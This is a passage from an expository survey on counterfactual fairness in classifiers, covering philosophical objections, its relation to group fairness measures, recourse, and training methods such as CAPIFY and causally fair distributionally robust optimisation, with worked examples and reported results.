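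They also quote a 1996 ruling in which an American appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". They read this test as covering only the direct effect. Under it, the man in the lender's model would be compared with the first twin in the table, the woman with education 1 and income 1, and the lender that approves on income alone would pass.

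The choice is harder in college admissions. In the model that Nilforoshan and colleagues use, race affects a student's educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. They suggest that a committee might accept the effect of race through preparation, because prepared students do better. It might reject the direct effect of opportunities on test scores, which could reflect access to coaching or cultural bias in the test. But a critic could reply that accepting the effect through preparation excuses an injustice, because unequal schooling caused the difference in preparation.

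The two paths also share their first arrow, from race to opportunities, so we can't separate the fair path from the unfair one by labelling the arrows that leave race. The calculation has to use the student's actual opportunities for preparation and the counterfactual ones for the test. If the college also recorded opportunities, the twin's file could show only one of the two values, and might not describe any student the model could produce.

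### Does it make sense to change someone's race or sex?

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to drawing causal arrows from sex to many of its supposed effects. A causal model assumes modularity, meaning that each mechanism could change while the others stayed the same. Path-specific counterfactuals depend heavily on this assumption because they change sex along some arrows but not others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, so sex is not a separate thing that causes them.

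They compare a person's sex to being Catholic. An individual Catholic can skip Mass or reject papal infallibility. But if all Catholics went to a temple on Saturdays instead of to church on Sundays, the word "Catholic" would mean something different, and we couldn't assume that being Catholic would have the same consequences as before. They argue that the link between men and mathematics is similarly part of what sex means in our society. On this view, we can't separate department choice from sex in the Berkeley case and then call the path through department choice fair.

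Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from theories of race. Sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to switch. Social constructivists tie race to history and power, which one person's record can't capture. Switching race makes most sense if race is a biological trait, a theory that scientists have largely abandoned. Kasirzadeh and Smart add that someone has to choose which counterfactual worlds count as similar to ours, and that this choice involves values. They sometimes describe counterfactual fairness as if it changed only race, but their question about what we are switching also applies to full twins.

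One reply, from Kusner and colleagues, is that experiments can change perceived race by changing the names on job applications. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, similarly says that experimenters manipulate signals of race, and that this is compatible with social constructivism. But a new name on an application doesn't change the applicant's schooling, so this reply supports treating two applications that differ only in the name as neighbours, but not twins whose education and income also differ.

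Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that race itself can be a cause. They compare race to colour. If a bird pecks at anything red, we can say that it pecked at a crimson object because the object was red, even though nothing can be red without being some particular shade. Similarly, race can be a cause even though nobody can change it without changing some of the features that make it up. The modeller has to state which features those are, so that other people can dispute the list. A twin of another race in the neighbourhood must therefore differ in the listed features, and any further differences are effects that we can still sort into fair and unfair.

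Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, compares a decision-maker's responses to two different people, which avoids switching anyone's race. The two people can share all their other traits, share only some of them, or differ as the groups do in society. Leavitt argues that all of these comparisons measure causal effects of race, and that the choice among them depends on what we want to know. In data from an experiment on political candidates, Hispanic voters showed a detectable preference for Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, but not when those traits had the same distribution across ethnic groups.

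A classifier is easy to study this way because we can give it any two files. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* allows a similar reading of counterfactual fairness, as a comparison between two hypothetical people with the same background variables and different protected attributes. On this reading, we can define the neighbourhood without claiming that the man in the lender's model could have been a woman. But we also lose the argument that twins deserve the same answer because they are the same person. We then have to explain why a man with an income of 1 should get the same answer as a woman with an income of −2, and not just as a woman with an income of 0.

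## Which other forms of fairness follow from the guarantee?

A classifier that gives the same answer throughout every causal neighbourhood treats twins alike and doesn't react to small changes in the noise terms. A regulator might also want the classifier to approve men and women at the same rate, to be equally reliable for both, and to give each applicant the right answer. The guarantee implies equal approval rates if the protected attribute has no causes and is independent of the noise, but it doesn't imply that the answers are correct.

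### Individual fairness

Under the causal fair distance, individual fairness is almost the same as the guarantee. Its threshold form requires the same answer for people within Δ of each other, which is what a constant neighbourhood means. The guarantee also implies Dwork and colleagues' sliding bound, which limits the difference between two people's outputs to L times the distance between them. With approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, two people within Δ have the same output. If they are further apart, their outputs differ by at most 1, which is less than their distance divided by Δ. The bound therefore holds with L = 1/Δ, or 20 for a radius of 0.05.

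Whether the guarantee carries over to another distance d′ depends on how d′ compares with the causal fair distance. If the causal fair distance between two people is never more than K times d′, the answer is constant within Δ/K under d′. No such K exists if two people are at distance zero under d′ but not under the causal fair distance. In *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) count people as similar if their records match apart from protected attributes. By that standard, the lender's rule X₁ + X₂ − S > 1 is unfair even though it treats twins alike, because changing S alone can alter its answer.

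In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues point out that two people are enough to prove a violation of individual fairness. Violations of group measures can't be proved this way, because adding one person to the data can change the verdict. But they object that the usual definition of individual fairness doesn't identify which of the two people the classifier mistreats. In their example, a classifier approves one person in a group of similar people and refuses the rest. Refusing that person too would satisfy the definition, although nobody would be better off.

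Counterfactual fairness also gives no reason to prefer approving both twins over refusing both when their answers differ. The earlier repair to the lender's first rule, X₁ + X₂ > 1, approves both, so half the population gets a loan. Refusing both would also treat twins alike, but only about 16% would get a loan.

The guarantee also does not imply meritocratic fairness, under which a classifier never prefers a less qualified person to a more qualified one. If a higher U₂ means a better applicant, a lender that approves only people with U₂ below −1 approves the least qualified applicants. Yet its unfair area is as small as that of a lender that approves only people with U₂ above 1.

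### Equal acceptance rates

Demographic parity requires a classifier to accept the same share of each group. The lender's first rule uses the score S + U₂, so it accepts 15.9% of people with S = 0, those with U₂ above 1, and 50% of people with S = 1, those with U₂ above 0.

The gap has to close once twins get the same answer, provided that S has no causes and is independent of the noise terms. To prove this, let U stand for all the unprotected noise terms. If twins always get the same answer, that answer depends only on U, so we can write it as g(U). Then

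P(accept | S = s) = P(g(U) = accept | S = s) = P(g(U) = accept)

The second step uses the independence of U and S. The last expression doesn't contain s, so every group has the same acceptance rate. The rule X₁ + X₂ − S > 1 accepts 15.9% of each group, and X₁ + 2X₂ > 1 accepts 32.7% of each.

The argument extends to a classifier that only sometimes treats twins differently. If S has two values, replacing everyone in one group with their twins gives a population with the same features as the other group. The acceptance rate can change only through people whose twins get a different answer, so the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates can't exceed those people's share of the population. For the first rule, the gap equals that share, 34%, because whenever twins get different answers, the lender approves the one with S = 1. In general the gap can be smaller, because differences that favour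 one group can offset those that favour the other.

The proof fails if the protected attribute has causes. Suppose marital status is protected, half of all applicants are over 40, and 80% of the over-40s are married, compared with 40% of the rest. A lender that approves everyone over 40 and no one else treats twins alike, because changing someone's marital status doesn't change their age. But it approves 67% of married applicants and 25% of unmarried ones. Someone who objects to this could protect age as well. Path-specific fairness doesn't ensure parity either, since effects that count as fair can produce different approval rates across groups.

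### Can equal rates show that twins get the same answer?

Demographic parity is much easier to check than counterfactual fairness, because it only requires counting the decisions each group receives. In 2023, Rosenblatt and Witter argued that the two are basically equivalent. Silva (2024) replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that counterfactual fairness implies parity only in the simplest causal models, and that parity doesn't imply counterfactual fairness even in those models.

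To illustrate the second point, suppose a feature X has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups. A lender that approves anyone with X above 1 accepts 15.9% of each group. If X = U for everybody, twins have the same X and get the same answer. But if X = U when S = 1 and X = −U when S = 0, the twin of someone with X = 1.5 has X = −1.5, and the lender refuses the twin. The two models produce identical data, so counting acceptances cannot distinguish them.

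Silva's counterexample covers all the cases between these two. Each person has two potential values of the feature, one for each value of S, with a correlation of ρ between them. We observe only one of the two values for each person, so we can't estimate ρ from either observational or experimental data. If ρ is 0.5, someone with X = 1.5 in the example above would have had only a 39% chance of approval had S been different.

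Silva argues that Rosenblatt and Witter's proof fails because it treats a number calculated from the data as if it were a person's real noise term. We can always construct such a number to be independent of S, but nothing in the data shows that a person would keep the same value if S changed.

Parity implies counterfactual fairness if we assume enough about the causal model. Take a linear score in our two-feature model, with total effect τ of S and noise part r. The lender accepts people with S = 0 when r is above the cut-off b, and people with S = 1 when r is above b − τ. As long as the score gives some weight to the noise, these two events are equally likely, as parity requires, only if τ is zero. Silva regards such results as much less interesting than a general equivalence, because they depend mostly on the causal assumptions. They also depend on the classifier's form. A lender that approved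 people with U₂ above 1 in one group and below −1 in the other would accept 15.9% of each, but about 32% of the population would have a twin who got a different answer.

### How the data were collected

Even when a classifier treats twins alike, its acceptance rates in a dataset can differ because of how people got into that dataset. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, compare counterfactual fairness with demographic parity and two other group measures:

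- Equalized odds requires equal acceptance rates among people with the same outcome, such as those who would repay.
- Calibration requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of the outcome in every group.

Outside unusual cases, a classifier can't satisfy all three. Anthis and Veitch show that the causal model determines which one matches counterfactual fairness.

When the recorded outcome contains errors that depend on the protected attribute, counterfactual fairness corresponds to demographic parity. An example is a predictor of reoffending where race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not whether the person commits it.

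When the outcome affects who enters the data, counterfactual fairness corresponds to equalized odds. For example, hospital data might include only patients who had laboratory tests, and both illness and wealth might make testing more likely. Suppose there are 100 wealthy and 100 poorer people, and half of each group are ill. All the wealthy people get tested. Among the poorer people, all 50 who are ill get tested, but only 10 of the 50 who are healthy. A classifier uses a marker that wealth doesn't affect, and flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones.

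| Among tested patients | Wealthy | Poorer |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 50 | 50 |
| Healthy | 50 | 10 |
| Share the classifier flags | 50% | 77% |
| Share of ill patients it flags | 90% | 90% |
| Share of healthy patients it flags | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 90% | 98% |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds but not the other two measures. It would flag half of each group if everyone were tested, so an auditor who checked parity in the hospital's data would wrongly suspect it of discrimination.

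When the features affect who enters the data, the corresponding form of fairness is calibration. For example, a bank might have records only of people who chose to borrow from it, and that choice might depend on their finances and on the protected attribute. If repayment depends only on the financial record, two borrowers with the same record have the same chance of repaying, regardless of their group.

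This last result needs a condition that Anthis and Veitch don't state. The prediction has to keep everything in the record that bears on the outcome, as a full estimate of the chance of repayment would. Suppose the bank approves both applicants with good records, 80% of whom repay, and applicants with excellent records, all of whom repay. If three quarters of the women it approves have good rather than excellent records, but only a quarter of the men do, then 85% of the approved women repay and 95% of the approved men, so the decision is not calibrated even though it is counterfactually fair.

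Anthis and Veitch also assume that the protected attribute has no causes and that its association with the outcome is "purely spurious". The second assumption means that once we know the protected attribute, only features it doesn't affect give more information about the outcome.

Anthis and Veitch's third assumption, faithfulness, excludes effects that happen to cancel exactly. It rules out Silva's counterexamples, in which the protected attribute affects individuals' scores but leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so they can prove an equivalence in both directions without contradicting Silva. They also suggest using existing tools for enforcing group measures to make classifiers counterfactually fair, but the assumption is hard to defend in that case. Training that rewards equal acceptance rates pushes the classifier towards effects that cancel, so we can't treat cancellation as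 an unlikely coincidence.

They tested the matches on the Adult census dataset, with a simulated protected attribute and one kind of bias added at a time. For their counterfactually fair predictor, the matching measure differed between the groups by at most 0.4 percentage points, while the other measures differed by 8 to 82 points.

### Equal robustness in each group

A classifier can look robust on average and still be more brittle for one group. Under the first rule, changing the noise terms by up to 0.05 while holding S fixed, which excludes twins, can alter the answer for about 3.2% of people on average, but for 2.4% of those with S = 0 and 4.0% of those with S = 1. The rate is higher for S = 1 because that group's cut-off is at U₂ = 0, and more people are close to it than to the S = 0 group's cut-off at U₂ = 1.

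The difference disappears if twins always get the same answer and S is independent of the noise. Whether someone's answer can change then depends only on their unprotected noise terms, whose distribution is the same in both groups. The share of people whose answer can change is 2.4% in both groups for X₁ + X₂ − S > 1, and 3.6% for X₁ + 2X₂ > 1.

But robustness to changes in the recorded features can still differ between groups. In the nonlinear version of the model, X₁ = 2S² + U₁ and X₂ = S − X₁² + U₂. Suppose the lender computes U₂ as X₂ − S + X₁² and approves anyone for whom it is above 1. Twins always get the same answer, but an error in X₁ matters more when X₁ is large, and X₁ averages 0 for people with S = 0 and 2 for people with S = 1. A data-entry error of size 0.05 in the record could change the answer for about 5% of the first group and about 10% of the second.

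Researchers have found similar disparities in trained models. Xu and colleagues studied adversarially trained image models in 2021. According to Ehyaei and colleagues, the training made models more robust but could also make them less fair, so Xu and colleagues added fairness constraints to it. Nanda and colleagues use the term "robustness bias" for a model being more robust for some subpopulations than for others.

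More recently, Li and colleagues attacked seven types of model in two ways. One attack was designed to make the model's answer wrong, and the other to make it vary between people whose records differed only in protected attributes. The first attack succeeded most often against a simple neural network, at 99%, but the second succeeded against that network only 25% of the time. For a transformer reading the same records as text, the figures were 92% and 52%. So a model's resistance to one attack was a poor guide to its resistance to the other.

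### Correct answers

A lender can give twins the same wrong answer. If people repay exactly when U₂ is above 1, a lender that approves only those with U₂ above 1.5 wrongly refuses someone with U₂ = 1.2 and their twin. At a radius of 0.05, it also wrongly refuses everyone else in their shared neighbourhood.

Ben-David and colleagues consider this a different kind of complaint. They imagine a university that rejects an applicant who goes on to graduate with distinction elsewhere. The applicant's later success shows that the university made a mistake. The applicant has a stronger claim of unfairness if the university accepted a friend from the same school with lower grades and test scores.

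Li and colleagues want a classifier to avoid both faults. Under their requirement, robust individual fairness, everyone similar to a person must get an answer that matches that person's true label, even after small changes to the input. They call a case "false fair" when all the similar people get the same wrong answer. On one unaltered test set, their model got 15.6% of cases wrong, and 13.7% of all cases were false fair. A test that only compared similar people would therefore miss nearly nine in ten of the model's mistakes.

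They then searched for small changes that would make the seven models fail. On average, only 27% of cases stayed both correct and fair. The search could produce false-fair answers in 16% of cases and answers that differed between similar people in 73%. These similar people aren't counterfactual twins, so the figures don't measure how often the models would treat twins differently.

If the classifier gives the same answer throughout a person's neighbourhood, and the true answer is also the same throughout, then a classifier that is right about that person is right about everyone in the neighbourhood. But we have to establish separately that the classifier is right about the person and that the true answer doesn't change.

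### The effort needed to reverse a refusal

Two refused applicants can face very different amounts of work to get approved. von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, call recourse individually fair if a person and their twin would need the same effort. They prove that counterfactual fairness doesn't ensure this, using a model with one feature, income measured relative to the average:

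income = U if S = 1, income = 2U if S = 0

A credit card company approves anyone with an income above 0, where income is U if S = 1 and 2U if S = 0. Twins always get the same answer, because U and 2U have the same sign. The company approves half of each group, and if these decisions are also correct, equalized odds and calibration hold too. But to be approved, someone with U = −1 needs to raise their income by more than 1 unit if S = 1 and by more than 2 units if S = 0.

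Requiring the same answer throughout a neighbourhood doesn't make the efforts equal. For the person with U = −1, the answer is constant at any radius below 1, yet the twin still needs twice the increase in income. Income seems a better measure of effort than the change in noise, because an applicant has to earn actual money. If we measured effort by the change in noise, the efforts would be equal, because both people need U to rise by 1.

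Ehyaei and colleagues also found the difference in 2018 census records of more than 195,000 people in California. Similar proportions of men and women earned over $50,000 a year, but women tended to find it harder to reach a higher income.

von Kügelgen and colleagues give conditions under which recourse is fair. The classifier must use only information that the protected attribute doesn't affect, and twins must have the same possible actions at the same cost. The second condition fails if, for example, the law bars one group from certain jobs.

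In one simulation, an ordinary classifier was 86.5% accurate, and the largest difference in effort between twins was 1.63 units. Using only unaffected features removed the difference but lowered accuracy to 65.5%. Adding the true noise terms of the affected features restored accuracy to 86.5% and kept the difference at zero. In practice those noise terms have to be estimated, so 86.5% is an upper limit on this method's accuracy.

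This equality has a drawback for applicants. If a classifier uses the noise term behind someone's income instead of the income itself, earning more doesn't improve their chances, because raising income doesn't change the original noise term. Twins then need the same effort partly because some kinds of effort no longer count. If the lender instead recalculated the noise term from the new income, a dollar earned would count for twice as much in one group as in the other, as in the credit card example.

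Advice based on the twins' shared neighbourhood also makes their effort equal, though it can require more effort from the twin who had the easier path. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that subsidies or tax breaks for the disadvantaged group may be a better remedy than changing the classifier.

The table shows what the guarantee implies for each form of fairness.

| Form of fairness | Does it follow? | Condition or reason |
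|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness, causal fair distance | Yes | It restates the guarantee |
| Individual fairness, another distance | Sometimes | The causal fair distance must be at most a fixed multiple of the other |
| Demographic parity | Sometimes | S must have no causes and be independent of the noise in the data |
| Equalized odds | Sometimes | Holds if the link between S and the outcome comes only from selection on the outcome |
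| Calibration | Sometimes | Holds if that link comes only from selection on features, and the prediction is a full risk estimate |
| Equal robustness to changes in noise | Sometimes | S must be independent of the noise |
| Equal robustness to changes in the record | No | The same error can matter more in one group |
| Preference for the better qualified | No | The classifier can favour low scores |
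| Correct answers | No | Twins can get the same wrong answer |
| Equal effort to reverse a refusal | No | Twins can be at different distances from the cut-off |

### Do fair rules leave everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan and colleagues object that causal fairness can harm the groups it is supposed to protect. They consider colleges that can admit a limited number of students and that value graduation and possibly diversity. They call a policy strongly dominated if another policy is better for every such college, however much weight the college gives to diversity. They prove that counterfactually fair and path-specifically fair policies are strongly dominated for almost every distribution of applicants, meaning that a distribution drawn at random would almost certainly not be an exception.

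Suppose, for example, that a college admits students in the advantaged group with scores above 80. Two students in the disadvantaged group have scores of 60 and 70, and their twins in the advantaged group have scores of 90 and 75. To treat twins alike, the college must admit the student with 60 and reject the student with 70. If students with higher scores are more likely to graduate, admitting the second student instead of the first would produce more graduates without changing the number of students from either group. The college could then give up a little of that gain to admit more disadvantaged students, and it would still have more graduates than if it treated twins alike.

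In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, for each causal definition tested, another policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. Counterfactual fairness did especially badly because it required admission by lottery.

The theorem assumes that the value of admitting a student and the value of admitting their counterfactual version have a joint density, so neither value determines the other. In our two-feature model, a person's noise terms determine their twin exactly. If the chance of repayment depends only on S + U₂, a person's chance also determines their twin's, and the theorem doesn't apply.

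A fair rule need not be dominated in that case. Suppose the lender can approve 15.9% of all applicants. Approving everyone with U₂ above 1 accepts 15.9% of each group. To maximise repayment, the lender would instead use a single cut-off of about 1.63 on S + U₂, which accepts 5% of people with S = 0 and 27% of people with S = 1. More loans would be repaid, but far fewer would go to the disadvantaged group, so people with different priorities could reasonably prefer either rule. Treating twins alike never forces the lender to pass over a better applicant for a worse one from the same group, because S shifts everyone's score by the same amount. If the effect of S varied from person to person, the problem would return.

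Their theorem also covers only preferences about graduation and diversity. It doesn't apply to someone who thinks it wrong in itself to treat twins differently and who might accept fewer graduates to avoid it.

Anthis and Veitch reach a more favourable conclusion by asking how accurate a fair predictor would be in an unbiased population. If the bias comes from selection on features, the counterfactually fair predictor that does best on the biased data is also the most accurate of all predictors, fair or unfair, in a population without that selection. The same is true for selection on the outcome if the outcome is equally common in the data and in the population. The hospital example fails this condition, because 62.5% of tested patients are ill, compared with 50% of the population. For errors in the recorded outcome, which is their main example, Anthis and Veitch find no simple condition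 that gives the same result.

In their experiment with selection on the outcome, an ordinary predictor was 87.7% accurate on the biased data and the fair predictor was 86.1% accurate. On the unbiased data, the fair predictor was more accurate, at 86.6% compared with 85.7%. With selection on features, the two did equally well. With errors in the recorded outcome, the fair predictor was 82.0% accurate on unbiased data and the ordinary one 80.3%, but a predictor trained directly on unbiased data reached 86.7%.

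The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the outcome. Anthis and Veitch assume that once selection and recording errors are gone, the protected attribute does not affect who falls ill or reoffends. In the simulated college, race affects how well prepared students are and therefore whether they graduate. A counterfactually fair policy ignores that difference in preparation, so it admits fewer people who will graduate. Before using either result, we need to know whether the disadvantage is only in the data or also affects what happens after the decision.

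When the protected attribute does affect what happens after the decision, equal treatment risks harming the person it is meant to help. Silva gives the example of a business owner who faces prejudice in the community where the business will operate. A counterfactually fair lender would give less weight to that prejudice, but the prejudice would still raise the chance of default, and the owner could end up in debt. Silva proposes spreading the cost of failure, for example through public or charitable funds or tax incentives for banks, so that the applicant doesn't bear most of it. Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead have the institution state how much it values diversity and choose the policy with the best expected results.

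## How can a classifier be trained to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood?

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training minimises the worst loss over a set of permitted changes to each input. In the AAAI paper, Ehyaei and colleagues use the causal neighbourhood B(v) as that set:

minimise over θ the average, over people (v, y) in the data, of [ the maximum of L(θ, w, y) over w in B(v) ]

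Here v stands for a person's features, y for their recorded outcome, such as whether they repaid, and θ for the classifier's parameters. The search takes each of the person's twins in turn, changes the noise terms slightly, recomputes the features from the causal equations and checks the loss.

Suppose a lender in the two-feature model scores applicants by X₁ + X₂ − 1, approves anyone above zero, and trains with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)) for people who repaid and log(1 + e^(score)) for people who defaulted. The person with S = 0, X₁ = 0.5 and X₂ = 0.2 scores −0.3, and the twin scores 0.7. If the person defaulted, the worst case is near the twin, where raising U₂ by 0.05 brings the score to 0.75, and the loss rises from 0.55 to 1.14. If the person repaid, the worst case is a score of −0.35, and the loss rises only from 0.85 to 0.88.

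This objective favours treating twins alike. Suppose we replace the twins' scores, −0.3 and 0.7, with their midpoint, 0.2. Whatever the outcome, the loss at 0.2 is lower than the larger of the losses at the original scores. We can do the same for every pair of twins, at any radius. So for any classifier that treats twins differently, another treats them alike and has a worst-case loss at least as low. A model flexible enough to represent this second classifier can be counterfactually fair without increasing its worst-case loss, although training may not find that classifier.

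### The CAPIFY regulariser

Ehyaei and colleagues found that training directly on the worst case gave poor accuracy. They replaced the maximum with a regulariser, a penalty added to the ordinary loss, and called the method CAPIFY. It adapts a regulariser that Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019 to make neural networks robust.

The derivation starts from the fact that a small neighbourhood is a union of balls, one around each twin. The worst loss in the neighbourhood is therefore the worst loss in any of these balls. Within one ball, write ℓ(δ) for the loss after the noise terms change by δ, and g for its gradient at the centre. If the loss were a straight-line function of the noise, it would change by δ·g. Let γ be the largest gap between the real loss and that straight line anywhere in the ball. Then

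ℓ(δ) ≤ ℓ(0) + |δ·g| + γ ≤ ℓ(0) + Δ‖g‖ + γ

With Euclidean distance, ‖g‖ is the ordinary length of the gradient. The worst loss in the whole neighbourhood is then at most the worst loss among the twins, plus the largest value of Δ‖g‖ + γ at any twin. CAPIFY turns these pieces into separate penalties and minimises the average of

L(v) + μ₁ × (worst loss among the twins) + μ₂ × γ + μ₃ × ‖g‖

The user chooses the weights μ. The penalty on twins promotes counterfactual fairness, and the other two promote robustness. The gradient penalty discourages steep changes in the loss, and the penalty on γ discourages departures from linearity, which the gradient doesn't measure. For logistic regression in a linear causal model, γ is negligible. With the score X₁ + X₂ and a radius of 0.05, for example, it is at most about 0.0003. For a neural network, γ can be much larger, and finding it still requires searching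 the ball.

CAPIFY computes g and γ only at the original person, not at each twin as in its derivation. This weakens the method, because a classifier can be steep around the twins without any penalty. The experiments also set every weight to 1, which made the gradient penalty twenty times as heavy as in the bound, where its weight is Δ = 0.05.

Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that, as with many fair learning methods, adding a regulariser does not guarantee that the trained classifier will be individually fair.

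### Results for CAPIFY

They compared CAPIFY with other training methods on two real datasets and four simulated ones, repeating each run with 100 random seeds. The real datasets were Adult and COMPAS (ProPublica's records of defendants), with sex as the protected attribute in both. They used neural networks with three hidden layers, except in two linear simulations, where they used logistic regression. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, then the share of people whose twin got a different answer.

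| Training method | Adult | COMPAS | Linear simulation | Loan simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80%, 18% | 68%, 17% | 68%, 43% | 85%, 35% |
| Adversarial | 80%, 18% | 68%, 14% | 59%, 90% | 81%, 27% |
| Causal adversarial | 80%, 18% | 67%, 10% | 59%, 90% | 67%, 26% |
| CAPIFY | 78%, 3% | 63%, 1% | 62%, 15% | 70%, 22% |

CAPIFY lowered accuracy by two points on Adult and five points on COMPAS. On Adult, it removed most of the unfairness between twins. The unfair area at a radius of 0.05 fell from 21% to 7% on Adult and from 21% to 6% on COMPAS. Nearly all of this reduction came from less unfairness between twins, since the share of people vulnerable to small changes stayed at 4% on COMPAS and rose from 4% to 5% on Adult.

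The simulations are less encouraging. On the loan data, CAPIFY lost 15 points of accuracy and still treated 22% of people differently from their twins. In a nonlinear version of the two-feature model, its accuracy was 45% and 36% of people had a twin with a different answer. According to the equations printed in the paper, everyone in that simulation has at least a 50% chance of a positive outcome, so approving everybody would have been more accurate and would have given everyone the same answer as their twins.

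In the linear simulation, which uses our two-feature model, standard adversarial training made the classifier much less fair, raising twin violations from 43% to 90%. Training may have favoured relying on S because its two values are too far apart for a small change to turn one into the other. A lender that approved everyone with S = 1 and nobody else would be right about 60% of the time, close to the 59% in the table. But this can't fully explain the result, because such a lender's answers would never change under small changes to the other features, and 26% of people remained vulnerable to those changes.

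Causal adversarial training did no better, although its search includes the twins. The optimisation seems to have stopped short of the minimum loss. When a person and their twin get different answers, one answer must contradict the recorded outcome, and the logistic loss for that answer is at least log 2, or 0.69. If this happens to 90% of people, the worst-case loss averages at least 0.62. Scoring everyone by U₂ + 0.5 would give an average of about 0.61, even with the small changes included.

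### Moving a whole population

Causal adversarial training gives every person the same radius. Ehyaei and colleagues later tried distributionally robust optimisation, which limits only the average distance that people move. An imagined adversary can replace the population with any other, as long as the average causal fair distance between people and their replacements is at most a budget ε. The classifier trains against the replacement population that is worst for it.

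Twins are at distance zero, so moving someone to a twin uses none of the adversary's budget. The adversary therefore moves everyone to their worst twin and uses the budget where changing the noise does the most damage. With a budget of 0.05, it can move everyone by 0.05, or move 1% of people by 5 and leave the rest where they are.

It would be impractical to search through all possible populations, but a duality theorem reduces the problem to a separate search for each person. The worst average loss equals

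the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + the average over people of the maximum over w of [ L(θ, w, y) − λ d(v, w) ] }

The number λ sets the penalty for distance. People move far when λ is small and less far as it grows, until hardly anyone moves except to a twin. Standard versions of this theorem assume that two different points are never at distance zero, but twins are, so Ehyaei and colleagues had to prove a new version that allows for them.

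For linear models, the search disappears altogether. Suppose the causal model and the score are linear and the protected attribute has a limited range. As before, let c be the coefficients of the noise terms in the score. For the logistic loss and several others, the worst average loss is exactly

(the average of each person's worst loss among their twins) + ε × K × ‖c‖

where K is the steepest slope of the loss, which is 1 for the logistic loss. The unfair area of a linear classifier split in the same way. With a budget of 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 for the score X₁ + X₂ and 0.11 for X₁ + 2X₂.

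The formula is exact because the adversary can move a few people very far. Once a person's score is far on the wrong side of the cut-off, each further unit in that direction adds almost one unit of logistic loss. Moving everyone by 0.05 raises the average loss less, because the loss is flatter at most people's scores. For the score U₂ + 0.5 in our two-feature model, the adversary can raise the average loss by about 0.02 if each person's movement is capped at 0.05, and by 0.05 if only the average movement is capped at 0.05. This method therefore guards against changes that are larger than those in the neighbourhood but affect fewer people.

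For squared-error regression, a similar formula holds for the square root of the average loss. For nonlinear models, Ehyaei and colleagues prove an approximation with an error of order ε². It again adds a gradient penalty to the worst loss among the twins but, unlike CAPIFY, it uses the largest gradient at any twin.

They tested the method with logistic regression, again with 100 seeds. The cells give accuracy and twin violations as before.

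| Training method | Adult | COMPAS | Linear simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79%, 2% | 68%, 22% | 69%, 38% |
| Adversarial | 79%, 4% | 67%, 16% | 67%, 19% |
| Causally fair distributionally robust | 73%, 0% | 66%, 1% | 66%, 3% |

On COMPAS and the linear simulation, the method removed nearly all the unfairness between twins and lost two or three points of accuracy. On Adult, ordinary logistic regression was already nearly fair, and the method lost six points of accuracy correcting the remaining 2%. It also raised the share of people vulnerable to small changes from 3% to 4%. Ehyaei and colleagues suggest that a linear causal model fits Adult poorly.

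Adversarial training halved twin violations in the linear simulation this time but had more than doubled them in the AAAI paper, even though both experiments used the same equations, logistic regression and ten passes through the data. These conflicting results make it hard to tell how standard adversarial training affects counterfactual fairness.

### Ignoring sensitive directions

Training with an average budget was already an established approach to individual fairness. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, introduced SenSR, which uses a set of sensitive directions in the space of recorded features instead of a causal model. An expert can supply these directions, or the researchers can learn them from data. The distance between two people ignores any difference along those directions.

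Each round of training has three steps:

1. For each person in a batch, find the input that maximises the loss minus λ times the squared distance moved.
2. Raise λ if the average squared distance is over budget, and lower it otherwise.
3. Update the classifier on the moved inputs, keeping the original labels.

In a linear causal model, a distance that ignores the right direction puts twins at distance zero. In the two-feature model, going from S = 0 to S = 1 changes (S, X₁, X₂) by (1, 2, −1), so the distance must ignore changes along this vector, not just changes in S. But it then ignores moves of any length in that direction, including ten times (1, 2, −1). Unless something else limits the inputs, a linear score therefore has an unbounded worst-case loss whenever S has any total effect on the score.

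No single direction works in the nonlinear version of the model, because changing S from 0 to 1 lowers X₂ by 5 for someone with X₁ = 0.5 but by 3 for someone with X₁ = 0.

Yurochkin and colleagues prove that SenSR produces a fair model if one exists that is also accurate. If some available model has a worst-case loss of at most δ, then the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds its ordinary loss by at most δ, plus a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. This guarantee is strong when δ is close to zero. In the linear simulation, though, outcomes are partly random, so δ can't be much below 0.6, which is about as large as the ordinary loss. The guarantee therefore rules out very little in that simulation.

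SenSR has this weakness because it compares each moved input with the recorded outcome, and so mixes unfairness with inaccuracy. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, separate the two by minimising

ordinary loss + ρ × R

where R is the largest average difference between the classifier's outputs for people and for their moved versions, within the budget. No outcomes enter into R, so it measures only unfairness. The user can choose ρ to decide how much accuracy to trade for fairness. In tests on predicting income, predicting occupation and detecting toxic comments, Yurochkin and Sun report better fairness than several other training methods achieved.

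With a causal fair distance and a budget of zero, R would be the largest gap between a person's output and any twin's, averaged over everyone. This seems a more direct penalty than CAPIFY's, which stays positive if the classifier makes any mistakes, even when it treats twins identically.

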